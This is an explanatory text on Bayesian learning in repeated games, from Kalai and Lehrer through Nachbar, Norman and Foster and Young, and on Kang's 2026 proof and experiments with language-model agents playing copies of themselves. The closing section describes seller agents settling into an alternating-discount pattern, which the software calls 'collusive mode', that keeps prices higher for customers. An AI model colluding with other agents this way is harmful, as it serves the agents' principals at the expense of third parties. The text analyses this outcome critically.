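Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who each know their own payoffs but not necessarily their opponent's. Each starts with a belief that assigns a probability to every complete plan the opponent might follow in the repeated game. After each round, the player updates these probabilities by *Bayes' rule*, multiplying each plan's probability by the chance that plan gave to the opponent's actual move and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The player always chooses the best reply to its current belief, taking future rounds into account.

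For example, suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma believes that the other either plays grim trigger or always defects. With the earlier payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger is the best reply if the player assigns a probability above about 6% to the other playing grim trigger. Below that, always defecting is the best reply.

| Player 1's belief in grim trigger | Player 2's belief in grim trigger | Round 1 | Later rounds |
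|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 10% | 3% | Only player 1 cooperates | Both defect |
| 3% | 3% | Both defect | Both defect |

Grim trigger begins by cooperating, so each player learns after one round which plan the opponent is following. From then on, both players forecast correctly and play best responses to each other, so they are in equilibrium. Their initial beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach.

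With more possible plans, learning can take longer, but the argument has the same steps:

1. Forecasts become accurate. Suppose the opponent's plan never randomises and the player initially gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Whenever the player's forecast gives the opponent's actual move a chance of half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true plan. That probability never falls and cannot exceed 1, so the player can make such a bad forecast at most nine times. A more general argument covers plans that randomise.
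2. The best reply to an accurate forecast is nearly the best reply to what the opponent really does.
3. When this is true of both players, their moves match those of an approximate equilibrium, even if they are wrong about situations that never arise. An opponent who seems to follow grim trigger may really follow tit-for-tat, for example, because the two look the same while both players cooperate. This does no harm, since the same moves also occur in an equilibrium where the opponent would react to a deviation just as the player expects.

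The first step depends on what Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth". Each player must initially give some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

### When players rule out what the other does

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the opponent's strategy is a reply to the opponent's own beliefs. Suppose that, in the game where two players get 10 each for matching and nothing otherwise, each player is certain that the other chooses A with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. Each will then count the other's moves and choose whichever action has been more common. But a player who does this is not choosing with a fixed probability, so each is using a strategy the other had ruled out.

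The players cannot avoid the problem by choosing each action with a fixed probability. A player who always chooses A might face an opponent who always chooses B. The player would learn to predict B and want to switch, because A would not be the best reply. The economist John Nachbar calls such an opponent an "evil twin".

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the problem is widespread. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense and they play best responses to those beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result to show, roughly, that no set of strategies can be at once small enough for players to learn to predict every strategy in it, large enough to contain their best responses, and diverse enough not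 to favour a particular outcome from the start. The problem may not arise in games where a player has a dominant action, because that player's best response does not depend on what they learn.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that the evil twin also hurts itself. An opponent who always chooses B against a player who always chooses A gets nothing, and would not keep choosing B if it were also replying best. Players therefore need to predict only the moves that well-chosen replies would produce. Norman proved that this is possible in coordination games if each player knows a limit on how many past rounds the other's strategy can depend on. Players can start by treating all strategies within that limit as equally likely.

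In matching pennies, the opponent gains by mismatching, so it can exploit a predictable player without hurting itself. Norman proves that in such games the conflict between predicting the opponent and playing a best reply remains for players who are not too patient.

### Rational opponents with unknown payoffs

The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young studied this case in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In their example, two people, A and B, play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

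If both players could predict each other well, no pair of certain choices would be stable. If A were certain to show heads, B would predict this and show tails, but A would predict that and switch to tails. At least one player must therefore be randomising.

A perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. For example, if B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if B's payoffs make heads and tails equally good at that forecast. B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Only finitely many sequences of moves are possible after a given number of rounds, so B has only finitely many possible forecasts. If B's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie at any of these forecasts is zero.

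James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to patient players, who could also threaten and reward each other. They considered any two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, and changed each payoff by a small random amount before play began. They proved that, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. This holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning from observed moves. The players' average behaviour may still approach equilibrium, as it does under some of the learning rules for matching pennies discussed earlier.

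More computing power would not help these players, because the difficulty comes partly from their perfect rationality. A player who makes noisy best replies can randomise when two payoffs are close but not equal. Foster and Young's later *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* gives players this kind of freedom. They give almost-best replies to a hypothesis about the opponent, test it against recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. They can stay near an equilibrium most of the time.

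### A proof for agents that sample from their beliefs

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapted the theory to language models that have had no extra training for the game. Kang makes two assumptions about the agents:

- **Bayesian updating:** the agent has beliefs about the opponent's strategy and updates them by Bayes' rule.
- **Asymptotic best-response learning:** after some point, the agent's plan for the rest of the game is always close to the best reply to its beliefs. It may play badly before then.

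The second assumption is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's requirement of an exact best reply in every round. Kang weakened that requirement because language models sample their answers and often do not choose the option with the highest expected payoff. In Kang's model, an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent at random, weighted by its beliefs, and plays the best reply to it.

On a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from sampling is at most

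1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the hypotheses)

This limit is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, it is 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of one hypothesis. It also disappears if the agent remains unsure between hypotheses that lead to the same reply.

Sampling can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. In the prisoner's dilemma example, two exact best-repliers who each give grim trigger a 10% chance will always cooperate. Two samplers with the same beliefs each draw grim trigger 10% of the time, so there is only a 1% chance that both cooperate in the first round. Otherwise, both defect from round 2 onwards. By its own beliefs, each sampler gives up only about 0.06 points per round on average, but the pair will probably get 1 point each per round instead of 3.

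Kang's theorem requires both assumptions, as well as a grain of truth. If these hold, then with probability 1 there is a round after which the agents' future play stays close to that of an approximate equilibrium of the remaining game. Closeness is measured with most weight on the next few rounds. Kang excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, for which Norman had shown that the conflict can persist.

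Kang also proved a version for agents that do not know their payoffs and see only noisy samples of them. Each agent samples a table of its own payoffs as well as a hypothesis about its opponent. The result does not contradict Foster and Young, because the theorem excludes the kind of game they studied and assumes that the true strategy and payoffs are among the agent's hypotheses.

Short-sighted agents, which predict only the opponent's next move and reply to it, have a weaker guarantee. Under similar conditions, they end up playing an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect.

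### Five games played by copies of one model

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, always playing against a copy of itself. There were five games:

- the battle of the sexes
- a prisoner's dilemma
- a promotion game, in which two sellers choose between a regular price, a discount and a price war
- the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work
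- a "lemons" game, in which a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy

Each pair played at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after the 200th and each later round. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

The *direct* agent chose an action with the model's reasoning switched off. The *short-sighted* agent predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, as GPT-4 did in Akata and colleagues' experiments. The *planning* agent used Kang's sampling method.

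In the first experiment, a round counted as a success if the two actions matched either a single-round equilibrium or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. Every method scored 100% in every game, except that the direct agent scored 0% in the lemons game.

In the second experiment, only the cooperative pattern counted. The prompt described the pattern and encouraged the agent to expect the other player to follow it. In a third experiment, Kang also hid the payoff table and showed each agent only its own noisy payoffs.

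| Game | Direct | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 72.7% |
| Promotion game | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons game | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |

With hidden payoffs, the other two agents followed the cooperative pattern at most 15% of the time in any game.

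The short-sighted agent fails partly because of its method. In every game except the battle of the sexes, the cooperative pattern requires at least one player to choose an action that is not the best reply for that round alone. An agent that correctly maximises its payoff one round at a time cannot follow such a pattern, however well it predicts.

### How well the theorem fits real models

The planning agent's success is weak evidence that a language model can plan this way by itself. The model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a short list of descriptions. An ordinary program then simulated how each possible reply would do over the coming rounds and chose the best, so the program was mostly responsible for meeting the second assumption. None of the three agents relied on the model's own reasoning to plan ahead, so a natural next test would be to switch that reasoning on and remove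 the program.

To support the first assumption, Kang cites theoretical and experimental work suggesting that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way when the task stays the same. The evidence from games is less encouraging. For example, DeepSeek-R1 lost heavily to a simple rock-paper-scissors program that a Bayesian player would have learned to beat if it had given the program's rule some initial probability.

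Kang's experiments also did not establish that the model sampled hypotheses in proportion to its beliefs. Kang prompted it to do so, but most of the models in the randomisation tests described earlier always picked the likelier option when asked to follow unequal probabilities. An agent that always picks the likeliest hypothesis would do just as well once it is nearly certain, but it could behave differently early on. In the prisoner's dilemma example with 10% beliefs, two such agents would never cooperate.

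The grain of truth is also a problem when both agents sample. An agent that draws a new hypothesis each round can act on one plan in round 1 and another in round 2, so its behaviour may not match any fixed plan on its opponent's list. To apply the theorem to samplers, Kang assumes that the opponent's strategy is on the list and that each agent carries out the plan it selects. In the experiments, however, the planning agent chose a new plan every round.

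Agreement was easier because both agents used the same model and the same strategy descriptions. In the second and third experiments, the prompts also steered them towards compatible expectations. In the promotion game, where the sellers take turns offering a discount, the prompt even assigned each seller's role its part of the pattern. This comes close to supplying the coordinated beliefs that Nachbar showed are otherwise hard to obtain. Agents from different developers may consider different strategies and expect different things of each other. Pairing different models, with separately written strategy lists and no suggested pattern, would be a much harder test.

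Convergence may also take too long to matter. Kang proved that play eventually settles near an equilibrium but gave no limit on how long this takes. Bayes' rule limits how many bad forecasts an agent makes, but it does not limit when the agent makes them. For example, if both players cooperate, a plan that imitates grim trigger for 1,000 rounds and then defects looks the same as grim trigger until round 1,001. Because Kang scored only rounds 190 to 200, the results do not show how quickly the agents settled, and many real negotiations would be over long before round 190.

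The scores are also based on counts of actions, so they don't show whether either agent could do better by changing its strategy. Two agents that cooperated unconditionally would get a perfect score in the prisoner's dilemma, although either could gain by defecting. A stronger test would freeze one agent and search for the best reply to it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with pricing algorithms.

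### A stable outcome can be a bad one

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee a good outcome. The two players who each assigned grim trigger a 3% probability predict each other perfectly after one round, yet they defect forever, as independent gradient learners usually do. In Kang's first experiment, mutual defection counts as a success because it is an equilibrium.

An equilibrium that is good for the players can be bad for others. In the cooperative pattern of the promotion game, the two sellers take turns offering a discount and punish any deviation with a two-round price war. The setting that encourages such patterns is called "collusive mode" in Kang's software. If the agents follow this pattern, customers see only one seller's discount at a time, whereas both sellers would offer one every round in the single-round equilibrium.
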